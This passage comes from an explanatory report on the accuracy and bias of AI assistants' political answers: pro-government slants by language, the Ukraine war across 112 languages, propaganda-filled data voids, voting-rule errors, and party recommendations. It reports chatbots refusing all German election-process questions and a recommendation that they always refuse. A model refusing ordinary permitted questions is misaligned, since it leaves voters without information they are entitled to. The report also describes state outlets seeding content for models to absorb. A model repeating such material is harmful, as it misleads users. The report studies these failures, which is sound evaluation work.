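By the time the paper appeared, the companies had retired most of the models it tested, so the researchers repeated the comparison on nine newer ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Model Audit*, another page on their website, reports that all nine still gave more favourable answers in Chinese about Chinese leaders and institutions.

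DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers favour the Chinese government in both Chinese and English, so the gap between the two languages is small. Its Chinese answer was the more favourable one in 59% of comparisons, not far from an even split. In English, it described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan, and its legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". An assistant can therefore appear balanced on this measure while repeating one government's line in every language.

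To catch this, the researchers also compared different models' answers in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit* explains how they combined the results into a single scale, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. Its odds of giving a more favourable answer than an average model were about 40 to 1, which means it would do so in about 40 of every 41 comparisons. An earlier DeepSeek model, R1, gave more favourable answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions about China.

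The rerun left out questions that a model refused to answer in at least one language, although the original study had counted refusals. These were 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Training data is probably only part of the explanation for DeepSeek's answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. This gives DeepSeek's developers a legal reason to adjust its answers. American companies don't face that requirement for the models they offer outside China, so training data is a more likely cause of the language gap in their models.

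### Press freedom in 37 countries

For the last study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live. Local media should supply much of what a model learns in that language about the country's politics. They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

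The less free a country's press was, the more often the answer in that country's language was the more favourable one. In the countries with the freest press, language made little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship for newer models.

This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Some of their languages, such as Turkmen and Tajik, have little text online. A model might write blander and more polite answers in a language it has learned less well, but then it should be more polite about every government, not just the local one. The researchers tested this by asking about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. They also got similar results when they compared answers with Spanish instead of English.

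Patriotic writing by ordinary citizens could still produce some of the pattern. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive on its own, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all together. That seems right for China, where they traced the newspapers' text into a training dataset and showed that it can change a model, but for the other 37 countries it is a reasonable inference.

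Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, says in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the results do not show that companies are trying to please governments, or that governments control their media with chatbots in mind. Now that the effect is public, governments have a reason to use their media to influence chatbots.

### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, tested many more languages on a single subject, the war in Ukraine. In September 2026, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with twenty statements about the war, arranged in ten pairs. In one pair, the first statement said that NATO's expansion bore substantial responsibility for the war, and the second said the same of Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated each statement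 ten times in each of 112 languages, which produced 67,200 scores.

Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The score could range from −100 (complete agreement with Ukraine's side) to 100 (complete agreement with Russia's). It was negative in every language, so the models leaned towards Ukraine, though to varying degrees.

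| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

Chupilkin then assigned each country the average score of its official languages and compared these scores with public opinion and government policy on the war. Where the models leaned less towards Ukraine, more people had a favourable view of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), and governments gave Ukraine less support in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries) and less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donor countries). The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is about half for aid but only 15% for UN votes.

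Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may explain this, because each side's propaganda spreads into other languages and then into training data. Chupilkin says the study did not trace any text into training data, and the results count against propaganda as the main cause. If Russian state media were responsible, Russian should be near the pro-Russian extreme, but the models leaned towards Ukraine more strongly in Russian than in Mandarin, and the Russian score is only three points from the average country's. The simpler explanation is that models learn from what speakers of a language write, and Estonians and Poles write about the war differently from people elsewhere who feel less threatened by Russia.

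Sango is the extreme case, with very little online text for propaganda to influence. Suppose a model rates the pro-Russian statements at 20 and the pro-Ukrainian ones at 74 in a language it handles well, for a balance of −54. If it handles Sango poorly and both ratings move halfway towards a noncommittal 50, they become 35 and 62, for a balance of −27. These balances almost exactly match the scores for Swedish and Sango, respectively. The model would appear to have moved towards Russia, but the shift would come only from its weaker grasp of what the statements meant.

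This also affects the map of countries. The Central African Republic has the most Russia-leaning score, −38.3, and Chupilkin notes that Russian military personnel have supported its army. But its official languages are Sango and French. If its score is the average of the two, French must be at about −49, close to the average for all countries, and the country's extreme position is due entirely to Sango.

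But muted answers can't explain the whole pattern. Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian have only a few million speakers between them, yet their countries come right after Ukraine at the pro-Ukrainian end. Mandarin, which has an enormous amount of text, is towards the other end. The correlation with aid is also the strongest of the three, even though most donors are wealthy countries whose languages are well represented online. The pattern among those countries is probably real, but the scores for the least-written languages are much harder to trust.

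Translation is another weakness, because software both produced and checked the translations. If it made "justified" stronger or weaker in some language, all three models would have rated the same faulty statement, so their agreement is weak evidence that the results are right. Chupilkin did not preregister the study (publish the plan in advance), although dropping any one pair of statements barely changed the order of the countries. A useful follow-up would have native speakers check the translations, then ask the models in all 112 languages about something unrelated to Russia. If the Sango answers are muted on that topic too, the cause is poor comprehension.

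### Data voids

When an assistant searches the web, the danger is greatest in a data void, a subject with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the results. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it applies equally to assistants that use them. Voids arise most easily around small or local events. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, points out that they can also arise when other publishers use paywalls or block AI companies' software, while state media remain free to read.

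In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers. It suggested that Russia was "grooming" the models by flooding the web with articles for them to absorb. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) criticized the report for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. The researchers ran their own test with 13 prompts on four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

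Almost all the Pravda citations came in reply to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda stories mainstream outlets had not covered. Successful grooming should have affected broader questions too, so Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids were the better explanation. The two explanations overlap, because publishing on subjects that nobody else covers is a good way to exploit a void, and the researchers accept that someone can create one deliberately. Still, their test suggests that people who ask ordinary questions in English rarely encounter the network. When an answer did cite it, the warning was often weak. About a third of the citations that did not support a false claim presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

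Openly Russian state outlets appear more often. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. About 18% cited a source with ties to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Answers to neutral questions cited state-linked sources 11% of the time, compared with 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

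Language made little difference in that investigation, which covered English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. All five have extensive independent reporting on the war, so a search in any of them can find plenty of reliable pages. This may explain the apparent conflict with the results for China.

### Fifteen false narratives

The most useful comparison of chatbots with ordinary web search is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026 by the American public broadcaster NPR. NPR reporters worked with NewsGuard to choose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had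 bombed it. The reporters put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to four search engines.

The chatbots debunked the false narrative in about three-quarters of their answers, and all six rejected the claim about the monastery. To count as a debunking, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI did not meet this standard when asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

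To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if its answer did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this standard, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, but Bing's failed to debunk most of them. The test favoured search engines, because one sound link was enough to pass even if a user might never click on it. The chatbots' advantage is therefore probably real, at least for questions like these.

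Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. This is reasonable for answers that NPR classed as muddled, but has less force for complete failures, which by definition contained no accurate analysis of the claim. Google also objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. This is correct, so the results do not measure how often ordinary users are misled. But data voids occur with unusual questions, so these are the right questions for testing this weakness. Microsoft's summaries no longer appear for the failed questions that NPR sent the company, so repeating those questions would be a poor test of whether the underlying problem remains.

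Three-quarters is also much better than GPT-5's result on the false-premise questions of Suzgun and colleagues, each of which changed one small detail of a real story. NPR asked about prominent falsehoods that NewsGuard had already identified, and a search could probably find published rebuttals of some of them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

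All of NPR's questions were in English. NewsGuard's own audit, published in July 2026, suggests that the results would be worse in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, again with neutral and leading questions. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of their English answers and 33% of their Mandarin ones. DeepSeek repeated them in 30% of its English answers and 50% of its Mandarin ones, but it gave only 20 answers in each language, so the difference is four errors. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly worse in English. The audit also lists Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0 among the products tested, and both were well out of date by then.

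The subject made at least as much difference as the language. The chatbots repeated false claims about Western countries in 15% of English answers and 25% of Mandarin ones, compared with 33% and 38% for claims about Taiwan. Asking in English offers much less protection on Taiwan, probably because few international outlets report its local news. For the petition story, Copilot cited an English-language site that French investigators had linked to employees of Chinese state media.

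None of these audits can fully separate the two routes, because a model's training may influence whether the assistant chooses a state outlet's page. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* describes a better-designed audit of Persian-language answers about Iran. It first tests models with their own companies' search tools, then gives every model the same search engine. Any differences that remain with the shared engine must come from the models, including how they word their searches and which results they use.

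## Telling voters how, when and where to vote

Arizona officials check the signature on each mail ballot against the voter's file. If the two do not match, the voter has a few days after the election to confirm that the ballot is genuine. In June 2026 researchers asked six AI models how long voters had. Five gave the limit as five business days, in English, Spanish or both. That used to be correct, but a temporary change in state law made the limit five calendar days for 2026.

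Election day was Tuesday 3 November, so five calendar days ended on Sunday 8 November, while five business days would have run until Tuesday 10 November. A voter who believed the assistant and contacted the county on Monday 9 November would have lost their vote.

The example comes from *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). This error can occur without propaganda. The United States has about 10,000 election jurisdictions, and each publishes its rules in its own way, according to *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) by Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects these rules into a single database.

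The rules also change, and pages describing the old ones often stay online. Minnesota once required absentee ballot witnesses to be registered Minnesota voters or notaries. It changed the law in 2024 to allow any adult US citizen, but the models frequently repeated the old requirement. For Pennsylvania, every model wrongly warned in at least one language that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the date on the outer envelope was wrong or missing, which a court had ruled against in 2025. An error like that could convince someone with a valid ballot that it won't count.

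Many rules also depend on the voter's circumstances. The researchers asked whether an Ohio voter who had missed the deadline to change their address could still vote. Models often sent the voter to the wrong polling place or exaggerated the consequences of casting a provisional ballot in the wrong location. Officials set provisional ballots aside until they have confirmed the voter's eligibility.

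An accurate answer can leave out a step the voter needs. Utah asks for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but in 2026 officials could accept a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about the number directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the fallback. Voters who don't know about the requirement will ask the broader questions, so they are the least likely to learn about it.

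### Ten states in two languages

De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten US states, such as whether voters need an ID, and five leading questions about disputed or false claims, mostly about fraud and security. They asked six models each question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available, which produced 2,400 answers. Seven analysts, helped by an AI model, compared the answers to the ordinary questions with full reference answers drawn from official sources.

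In English, 71% of these answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct on the main point but left out something that could cause trouble for a voter, such as a deadline, and 12% were outdated or wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were outdated or wrong.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Drop in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
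| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | over 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | over 20 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | over 20 points |

GPT-5.5 cost about ten times as much per answer as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers tested the default free model from every company and found that some free products are much better than others. Because they tested only free models, their data do not support their conclusion that voters without paid subscriptions are more likely to get incomplete guidance.

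The results for individual states suggest two causes of error. In Arizona no model got more than 70% of answers fully right, and the scores were within 23 points of each other, so all the models probably had trouble finding current information. In North Carolina the scores ranged from 27% to 87%, so good information was evidently available, and some models used it much better than others. However, each score is based on only 30 answers.

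A typical American voter would probably get somewhat better answers than these, because ISD chose the states partly for their recent rule changes and lawsuits. It also accessed five of the six models through an API, the connection software developers use, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps.

A later study of seven products, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), found a similar error rate. NPR reported the results the day before the election. Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that in October 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's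 safeguards may not have been active because IFPG had run part of the study through the API. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and website answers and found them similar.

Questions that depend on an exact address are harder still. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that the *Washington Post* examined 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an address 48% of the time, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22% of the time, so about 41% of attempts produced the right district. Wilkins calls the 48% an error rate, but finding no district does less harm than naming the wrong one, because the voter knows to look elsewhere.

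### What the Spanish answers left out

Omissions account for about 10 points of the 16-point gap between the English and Spanish answers. When the researchers asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, 77% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but they more often lacked a deadline, an exception or part of a list of accepted documents. Literal translation also blurred some distinctions, such as the one between a polling place and a county election office.

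The Hindi gap in news answers probably came from poor searches. Here, though, the models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages, so the loss seems to occur mostly when they write the answer. Some models may also have skipped the search. Only a third of answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish.

De la Fuente and colleagues doubt that the gap will close by itself as models improve. The table partly supports them. GPT-5.5 had the best English score and the smallest drop, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored nearly as well in English and still dropped by more than 20 points.

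The English and Spanish questions were not always identical. Only the English version of the Michigan question about voting by mail also asked whether voters had to request a ballot before every election, which invited a fuller answer. A mismatch like this can't explain a 16-point gap across 150 questions, but anyone repeating the study should correct it.

The gap between English and Spanish almost disappeared on the leading questions. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. An AI model scored these answers, and analysts checked 5% of the scores.

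Journalists and officials have spent years rebutting claims of election fraud, so a search easily finds the rebuttals. The models did less well on vaguer subjects. Five of the six gave no rebuttal when asked about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina, although this may partly be due to a flaw in the test. Illegal ballot collection took place in the state's 9th District in 2018, and one of the researchers' questions was about that case, so a flat denial would not have been a good answer.

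An assistant that quite reliably tells voters the last election was not stolen can therefore be much less reliable when they ask how to vote in the next one.

### Zero errors in one study, 12% in another

*AI and Elections*, published in August 2026 by the American nonprofit States United, seems to contradict these results. In autumn 2025, States United found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI search summaries and 8.2% of answers from ChatGPT. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses.

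Both studies can be right, mainly because their questions were so different. The 402 responses came from about three dozen questions, which the researchers asked repeatedly. Some were very easy, such as the date of the general election. ISD asked 150 ordinary questions, including many about exceptions and recent changes to the law. It also counted an answer as inaccurate if it presented a conditional outcome as automatic.

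States United tested only ChatGPT and Google, while ISD's average includes several weaker models. In ISD's test, just 11% of GPT-5.5's English answers fell short in any way, including omissions. During the second round, Google also stopped writing summaries for many election questions and showed only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contained no factual statements that could be wrong.

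Whether an answer is correct can also depend on when the test is run. In early 2026, Arizona moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July. In June, Muse Spark gave the August date, which had been correct at the start of the year.

The fall from 7–8% to zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the first round used three questions in six states and the second used a longer list in only three of those states. The products probably did improve, but we can't tell by how much from these two rounds.

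States United says that accurate answers were often inadequate. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, its list of candidates was incomplete 88.9% of the time, and a voter who sees a partial list has no reason to suspect that names are missing. Arizona was the worst case, with at least nine declared candidates and more still able to file.

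The study seems too pessimistic in describing this as a structural limit of systems that update only periodically, because an assistant with web search can open a state's official list of candidates when someone asks. ChatGPT instead relied heavily on Wikipedia, linking to it more than five times in an average answer about candidates for governor. Choosing better sources would solve much of the problem.

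### Tests in Germany, the European Union and Tunisia

German election rules are far more uniform than American ones, but chatbots have struggled with them too. In January 2025, a month before the federal election, Weinmann and Allen of the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International put 15 questions about the electoral process to six chatbots in German and English (*Inconsistent and Unreliable*).

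Gemini and Copilot refused to answer any of these questions. Weinmann and Allen report that 16% of responses in German and 7% in English were false or misleading, but these percentages appear to include the refusals in the total. For the four chatbots that answered, the rates were about 23% in German and 10% in English. The official information about German elections is in German, so a shortage of German pages can't explain the difference. The difference amounts to about eight answers, so it is at best weak evidence that the chatbots are less accurate in German.

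Some of the errors resembled those in Arizona. Only Perplexity accounted for a 2023 reform that changed how parliament allocates seats. When asked in German when voters receive their official notification, Grok said that voting documents would go out from 10 February. But notifications arrive four to six weeks before election day, which was 23 February.

Democracy Reporting International had found similar problems before the 2024 European Parliament elections, when the chatbots did worst in Portuguese and Turkish. They failed to explain, for example, that most EU countries register voters automatically. Two months later, Gemini was refusing all questions about the electoral process. Copilot refused them in English but still gave wrong answers in other languages. Four chatbots tested during Tunisia's 2024 presidential election also had limited reliability.

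Weinmann and Allen recommend that companies make their chatbots refuse all questions about how, when and where to vote. This was reasonable when almost a quarter of the German answers were false or misleading, provided that the chatbot told voters where to look instead. Refusing is harder to defend for a model as accurate as GPT-5.5, especially if the voter would not look anywhere else.

### Official links, better data and specialized assistants

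In January 2024, election officials and other experts working with the AI Democracy Projects judged 51% of 130 answers from five models inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The simplest remedy is to send voters to an official website, but none of GPT-4's answers mentioned CanIVote.org, the voter information site that OpenAI had promised that month to direct people to.

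Assistants can refer voters to official election sites when they can't answer a question themselves. ChatGPT could not work out the nearest polling place without an address, and it mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers to that question, but in only 33.6% of its other answers. Adding a link to the state election site to every answer would be easy and would help voters who want to check what they are told.

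But a link does not correct a wrong answer, and many people never open it. Citing official pages does not guarantee a good answer either. In ISD's test, the two best models were GPT-5.5 and Gemini, though government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. Official sites can also have outdated pages, so de la Fuente and colleagues urge election officials to find and remove them.

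A more ambitious remedy is to give the assistant current data in a form that software can read. Democracy Works keeps its database current with help from state and local officials. Companies can use the database to answer questions directly, or they can send users to TurboVote, Democracy Works' website for voters.

OpenAI chose the first approach. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), it announced on 20 October that ChatGPT was using the database across languages in the United States, with links to official sources. This could fix errors like the one about Arizona's deadline, if the database has the right rule and the model reports it in full. It might also narrow the Spanish gap, but the model still has to write the answer, and it seems to leave things out at that step. ISD and States United ran their tests before the integration was live, so neither measured its effect.

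When people ask about voting on Claude's website, Anthropic shows a banner above or beside the answer that directs them to TurboVote. The banner does not depend on the model getting its facts right, but an incorrect answer can still appear next to it.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of questions about the midterms, and concludes that users consistently get up-to-date information. Searching does not guarantee this, because a search can find last year's rule. In ISD's test, which used different questions, the same model had web search and gave accurate, complete answers to only 64% of the English questions.

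These arrangements also have weaknesses. The database covers elections in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people, according to Democracy Works (2026), so residents of smaller places may get less help with local votes. If several assistants rely on one supplier, a mistake in its data could reach all their users at once. The supplier also needs the trust of both parties. Stoll attacked the arrangements in the conservative *Daily Wire* (*AI Giants Turn To George Soros-Funded Nonprofit For Election Information*) because Democracy Works has liberal donors. A database's funding doesn't determine whether its deadlines are correct, and anyone can check them with the state, but some voters may still distrust the answers.

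Specialized assistants are a third option. VoteMate, a nonprofit's assistant, answers questions about a voter's own ballot using data from Democracy Works, the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia and other selected sources. Limiting its sources should reduce outdated answers, but ChatGPT now uses some of the same data, so VoteMate's advantage over ChatGPT on deadlines and polling places may be small.

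Researchers at Stanford plan to compare VoteMate with leading general models on accuracy, neutrality and willingness to answer, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*. They have already run an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, but it tested an earlier guide based on Ballotpedia. Participants rated that guide as accurate, but their ratings are weak evidence of its accuracy, because someone who doesn't know the deadline for fixing a signature can't tell whether an assistant has got it right.

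The University of Maryland checks the accuracy of its own voter assistant, VIOLETS. An AI judge with web search scores the answers, and researchers review the low-scoring ones. This method can test many questions with little manual work, but the judge could find the same outdated page as the assistant and mark a wrong answer as correct. The comparison model, GPT-4o-mini, also poorly represents current assistants.

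### Which countries get these arrangements

The companies have made most of these arrangements for the United States. OpenAI's agreement with the Associated Press provides live vote counts there and in Brazil, but the database of voting rules covers only US elections. For other countries, OpenAI promises to keep improving web search with source links. In April, Anthropic said it would add a banner for Brazil's elections and look to expand to other countries later.

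The think tank Demos asked AI services about three real constituencies in Scotland's 2026 election and received misinformation in response to 34% of its questions, according to anchorchange's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*. Some answers gave the wrong election date, and some falsely claimed that voters needed to show ID. The newsletter's author, who is on the board of Democracy Works, guesses that the AI companies gave Scotland a low priority.

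People in countries given low priority for protection may still often use AI to find election information. One in five UK adults said they had used an AI chatbot or search service to find information about the elections in question. A Pew survey in late October found that 8% of US voters had asked a chatbot for election information. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks, but it is not clear that the United States, which has the most protection, needs it most.

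Many other countries would be easier to serve. Where one national authority sets the rules, as in much of Europe, it could publish dates, eligibility rules and voting methods in a single file that every assistant could read, so no organization like Democracy Works would need to gather them from thousands of offices. Countries with disputed elections or a partisan election authority are harder to serve, because an assistant that relied on the official file would repeat whatever the government put in it.

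## Recommending a party or candidate

People ask AI assistants whom to vote for, although testers have no official answer to check the advice against, as they do for a voting deadline. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a liberal Democrat named Taylor asked Claude for strategic options before the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles. She wanted to stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, from taking one of the two places in the general election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council.

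Whether this was good advice depends on the state of the race. A vote against Pratt counts most when it goes to the rival who is closest to losing second place to him. If Bass was safely in first, that rival was Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced, so the advice did Taylor no harm.

Most tests study the narrower task of matching a person's views to a party. Testers can invent a voter whose views are identical to one party's, so they know which party the assistant should name.

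### How many people ask

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, a consortium of universities surveyed 1,220 people on how likely they were to ask an AI tool for advice on candidates, parties or election issues. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports that 10% said they were likely to, 13% said they might and 77% thought it unlikely. Among people aged 18 to 34, 17.2% said they were likely to ask, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

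AlgoSoc extrapolates this to 1.8 million people, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children. The question also covered people who would only ask about an issue, so fewer would probably ask which party to choose. But AlgoSoc suspects that some respondents were embarrassed to admit they would ask.

One in seven British voters were open to using a chatbot to decide how to vote in the May 2026 local elections, and almost 5% had already done so, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026).

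A higher British figure, 13%, is the share of eligible voters who used conversational AI to find information relevant to their vote in the 2024 general election, according to Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox*. The Christian charity CARE (2026) describes the same 13% as people who sought advice on how to vote. Looking up a party's housing policy differs from asking an assistant to pick the party, and there is different evidence on how well assistants do each.

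### How a voting advice application finds a match

A voting advice application shows the voter a list of political statements to agree or disagree with. Its makers have already recorded each party's position on the same statements, and a published formula compares the voter's answers with those positions.

In a simple version, agreeing counts as +1, a neutral answer as 0 and disagreeing as −1. The gap on one statement is the difference between the voter's number, v, and the party's number, p, ignoring the sign. The distance D between the voter and the party is the sum of these gaps. Each gap has a weight, w, which is larger if the voter marks that statement as important:

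D = w₁|v₁ − p₁| + w₂|v₂ − p₂| + … + wₙ|vₙ − pₙ|

The largest possible gap on a statement is 2, so the match is 1 − D/(2W), where W is the sum of the weights. Suppose there are three statements, all with a weight of 1:

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B | Gap to A | Gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rents | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Raise the pension age | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Build nuclear power stations | +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
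| Distance | | | | 2 | 3 |

Party A's match with the voter is 1 − 2/6, or 67%, and Party B's is 1 − 3/6, or 50%, so the application ranks Party A first.

The result depends on the makers' and the voter's choices. If the voter gives nuclear power double weight, the distance to Party A rises to 4 while the distance to Party B stays at 3. The matches become 50% and 62.5%, so Party B comes first. Party B also comes first, by 75% to 50%, if the makers leave out the statement about rents. Reasonable people will disagree about which statements to include and whether a party's vague paragraph on pensions counts as neutral.

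But anyone can see these choices and object to them, and the same answers always produce the same result. An assistant has no published method, and nothing in how it writes a reply requires it to compare the voter with every party on every statement. It can return a ranking with percentages that looks like a voting advice application's output without having done the calculation.

### Two parties out of fifteen

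Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority compared four well-known chatbots with the voting advice applications Kieskompas and StemWijzer. It used the applications' statements to build 200 voter profiles for each party, asked the chatbots which three parties best suited each profile, and checked whether the advice matched the party the profile was built for.

In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's radical-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) also reports that the chatbots almost never put some parties first, including the Christian democratic CDA and the farmers' party BBB, even when a profile matched one of them exactly.

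The authority spread its profiles evenly across the 15 parties, so a perfect matcher would have named each party equally often, and any two parties together would have received about 13% of first recommendations. The even spread also means that the 56% can't be explained by many Dutch people holding views close to those two parties, as it could have been if the authority had used real voters.

These figures also give a minimum error rate. The chatbots recommended PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases, but only 13% of the profiles belonged to those two parties. Even if the chatbots placed all of those profiles correctly, at least 43% of all first recommendations went to one of the two parties when the profile belonged to another party. For the chatbot that recommended the two parties first in over 80% of cases, the minimum is about 67%.

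Some of these errors were near misses, because parties with similar programmes agree on most statements, and the right party may have ranked second or third. But the errors followed a pattern that *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) calls a vacuum cleaner effect. The chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA for most left-wing progressive profiles and the PVV for most right-wing conservative ones, and almost never recommended parties in the centre. A voter with moderate views would have got the impression that Dutch politics consists of two camps.

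This may be partly because large parties get more attention online. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* described another Dutch test that month and gave this as the reason chatbots mainly name large parties. In that test, ChatGPT recommended the liberal party D66 because it had recently been in government, which has nothing to do with the voter's views.

Local elections should then be harder, because many parties stand in only one municipality and little is written about them. The Dutch authority warned on 12 March 2026 that chatbots ignore such parties, according to a story listed under NL Times' *voting aid*. Erikson reports that the authority had found chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post from an email company, reports that under 1% of recommendations named a specific local party, across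 ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral. The right share depends on how many of the test voters were closest to a local party. But local parties often win a large part of the municipal vote, so it is hard to think of a fair mix of voters for whom under 1% would be right.

In Denmark too, ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), which concludes that both chatbots are unsuitable for election advice.

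### Left-wing voters in Japan

The most detailed evidence on why this happens comes from Japan. In the week before the general election of 8 February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall described invented voters to five models, varying the voters' gender, region, type of area and policy views. Their working paper, *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, draws on 36,300 observations.

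The models based their recommendations mostly on voters' policy views, not on stereotypes about gender or region. Changing a voter's policy views moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing gender or region moved them by 0.5 to 7 points.

All five models sent voters with left-leaning views to the Japanese Communist Party, although other parties held identical positions on the relevant issues. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the five were the same Grok model with different search settings. Still, the researchers found the same patterns when they repeated the test in March on the four most powerful models then available.

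They attribute the pattern to the information environment, and Stanford APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research centre, summarizes the cause as the information that AI systems can access. If that is right, better reasoning will not correct the advice, because a model can't base a recommendation on positions it never finds. A party could also gain recommendations just by publishing more material that the models can read.

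### The Hungarian election

In Hungary, the assistants overlooked the party that went on to win the election. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group known as Liberties, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026, about three weeks before the vote. It took party positions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, and built five profiles, each with exactly the same views as one of the five parties with a national list. Voksmonitor was not yet public, so the assistants could not look up the answers there.

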